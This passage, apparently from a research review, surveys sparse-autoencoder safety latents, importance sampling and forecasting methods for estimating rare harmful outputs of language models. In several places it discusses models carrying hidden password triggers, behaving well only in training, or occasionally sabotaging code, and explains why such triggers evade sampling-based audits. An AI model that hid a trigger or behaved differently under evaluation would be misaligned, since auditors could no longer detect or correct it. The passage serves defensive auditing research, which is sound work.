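In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using text about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism. To find safety-related latents, they wrote pairs of queries that were as similar as possible, with the concept in only one of them, and looked for latents that fired on one query but not the other. They published explanations of 1,758 safety-related latents.

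They also compared SAEs that differed in how many latents could be active at once. The table shows the results for the MLP in one middle layer.

| Active latents | Reconstruction error | Safety-related latents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The SAE with by far the best reconstruction had no safety-related latents, so a developer who chose by reconstruction error would have picked the only SAE that was useless for finding them. The activations have only 2,048 dimensions, so an SAE with 2,000 active latents can rebuild almost any input without learning meaningful directions.

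The safety latents are still far from complete detectors. The model confidently identified OnlyFans as an adult site, but three latents that responded to other adult sites barely fired on it. Latents for exploitation fired much more weakly on a harmful request in Hindi than on the English version, and the model refused only the English one. Weng and colleagues use two scores to choose an SAE, and one of them counts a latent only if it distinguishes more than 25% of the pairs in a domain. This leaves out latents for narrow topics, such as a single weapon.

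### Concepts nobody has named

Someone has to choose the topic of a specialized SAE. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE built from poor seed texts can miss relevant concepts, and Weng and colleagues' four domains do not include deceptive behaviour or self-replication. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger has no seed text to start from. Tilted risk doesn't require a topic, but the feature must occur in the training text and cause unusually large errors.

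The supposed strength of SAEs is discovering concepts that no one has named in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the recovery principle, argue in *Position* that this is the best use of SAEs. They point out that the disappointing results for SAEs come mostly from tasks with a known concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions basketball players. SAEs have done better when the task is to find the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents before it completes a rhyme.

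The paper also argues that an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in detection. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protest attract more readers, they can label the headlines for protest directly and test the idea without the SAE. This works well against false discoveries, but it doesn't help with missed ones, because a concept with no latent in the SAE gives researchers nothing to test.

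Researchers can also miss rare concepts that do have a latent. Suppose a concept appears in 20% of headlines and raises engagement by 0.2 standard deviations. It explains 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.64% of the variance in engagement, by the variance formula for an on-or-off feature. A concept that appears in one headline in 10,000 and raises engagement by 3 standard deviations explains only 0.09%. A researcher who ranked latents by how well they predict engagement would put the second concept far below the first, although its effect is 15 times as strong.

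The case for discovery therefore holds for unknown concepts that are reasonably common in the data. Researchers can extend it to rarer concepts by selecting data by behaviour. Someone who doesn't know why a model occasionally sabotages code can still collect examples of the sabotage, and whatever triggers it will be much more common in that collection than in the full dataset. This requires knowing the behaviour and having enough examples of it.

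### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

If a model misbehaves once in a million runs, a test of 65,000 runs will usually find nothing, so it can't distinguish that model from one that misbehaves once in a trillion runs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating such small probabilities. They took language models with one to four layers and looked for output tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They established the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each method only 65,536 runs.

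The best methods used *importance sampling*, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the idea to larger models by steering them towards harmful answers. Suppose a model answers a question harmfully once in 10,000 tries and its steered version does so half the time. A harmful answer is then on average 5,000 times as likely from the steered version, so each one counts as 1/5,000. In 500 samples, the steered version gives about 250 harmful answers, and the estimate is

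250 × (1/5,000) / 500 = 0.0001

Each answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. These weights are easy to calculate because a model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated sampling requires.

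They also showed how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A judging model classified the answers, and with 10,000 per request, even a false positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag 63% of the requests. But the same test flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo 3 7B, so most of the 74% must be real unless the judge's false positive rate was much higher on Llama's answers.

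Importance sampling fails if nobody can find a way to make the event common. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, although the probability of that hash is easy to work out by treating the output as random. A model triggered by a secret password may present a similar difficulty.

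Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to estimate probabilities from activations without finding an example. Their main method of this kind whitens the activations, splits each one into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With n real activations, this gives n² artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output. The method did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling.

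They suggest that such methods might one day detect a model that behaves well only in training, if the inputs cover every situation the model could meet. But the probabilities would be extremely small. Their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so three random tokens match a particular three-token trigger about once in 110 trillion tries, far less often than the one in a billion that they tested.

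### How to score a rare estimate

The choice of score matters here too. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹², which looks excellent. Wu and Hilton instead used a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate 100 times too low has a loss of 94.4, while one 100 times too high has a loss of 3.6. An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, so the researchers first adjusted the estimates using the known probabilities, which nobody would have in real use.

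Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and includes an optional "rarity premium". With the premium set to 1, the same relative error counts ten times as much for an event that is ten times as rare. They also developed a method that breaks a rare event into more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be the last of six steps, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has occurred.

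The new method beat Wu and Hilton's activation method in two of the three models, and nearly tied with it in the third, when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older method could win because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that someone auditing a model for catastrophic risks may therefore prefer the older method.

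### Forecasting from a small test

Knowing the risk of one prompt is not enough to predict what will happen across millions of prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make this prediction by extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts in a small test. They measure the probability that the model misbehaves on each prompt, then fit a curve to the ten highest values.

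Suppose the riskiest prompt in 10 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 100 a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in prompts will shrink it by the same factor, so the riskiest prompt in 1,000 should have a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵ and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10⁻²·⁵, or 0.3%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the risk from 90,000 requests, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

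The method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution and that risk rises smoothly towards the extreme. A hidden trigger, such as a password that makes the model misbehave, would break the second assumption, because probabilities measured on prompts without the password can't be used to predict what happens when someone types it. Jones and colleagues also did not test adversaries who adapt their prompts to the model.

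*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes agents to make forecasts of this kind more accurate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of real use become imprecise when an event is rare enough.

The ideal guide for the search would be the probability, at each point in an unfinished answer, that the rare event will still happen. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that before the first token, this probability is the number researchers want to estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead use the model's internal representations, repeatedly shifting the sampling effort towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to lead to the event. This method needs no steered or retrained model.

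None of these methods finds the feature behind a behaviour, but some produce real examples that researchers can use to train a probe or measure a latent's recall.

### Reporting by frequency band

Developers could make rare features visible by reporting a separate result for each frequency range instead of a single average. Vafaii and colleagues did this for BeFOND when they divided synthetic features into fifths. For real text, bands that each cover a factor of ten would be more informative, because the rarest fifth of a language model's features could range from one in a million tokens to one in a billion. For each band, the developer would report the number of concepts tested, the share that have a latent, the recall of those latents, their false alarms per million tokens, and the number of real cases used to calculate these figures.

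The last number matters because random text contains few rare cases. Even with 30 cases, a recall estimate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

| Frequency of the concept | Expected cases in 10 million random tokens | Random tokens needed for about 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 30 million |
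| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 3 billion |

Running an SAE on 30 million tokens takes little compute compared with training one, which often takes billions of tokens. Labelling 30 million tokens is harder but possible, since Claude rated about 20 million in the Anthropic study of sensitivity described earlier. For the rarest band in the table, labelling every token is unrealistic, so a developer would have to oversample likely cases and use weights to correct for the oversampling.

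Suppose a collection of a billion tokens contains 1,000 cases of a concept, and a search flags 100,000 tokens, including 900 of the cases. The developer labels 5,000 of the flagged tokens, or one in 20, and finds about 45 cases. Multiplying by 20 correctly gives about 900 cases among the flagged tokens. Labelling 5,000 random tokens from the whole collection would probably have found none.

The remaining 100 cases are hard to find. If the developer also labels 100,000 of the unflagged tokens, the chance of finding even one is only about 1%. A case found this way would count as 10,000, raising the estimated total from 900 to 10,900. It would also dominate any estimate of recall. The 46 cases would be equivalent to only about 1.2 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights).

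Even if the developer found no missed cases, the result would still be compatible with up to 30,000 of them at 95% confidence. To show that the search had missed fewer than 100, the developer would have to label about 30 million unflagged tokens without finding a case. Oversampling therefore reduces the labelling needed to measure recall on the kinds of cases a search can find, but not the labelling needed to show that the search finds every kind. Using several different searches, such as keywords, similarity of meaning and a steered model, would make it less likely that they all miss the same kind of case.

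Frequency bands also require a list of concepts, so they can't include features that nobody has thought of. For those features, a developer can at least report how rare one can be and still be likely to appear in the test data. In 10 million random tokens, a feature that fires independently on one token in 3.3 million has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.
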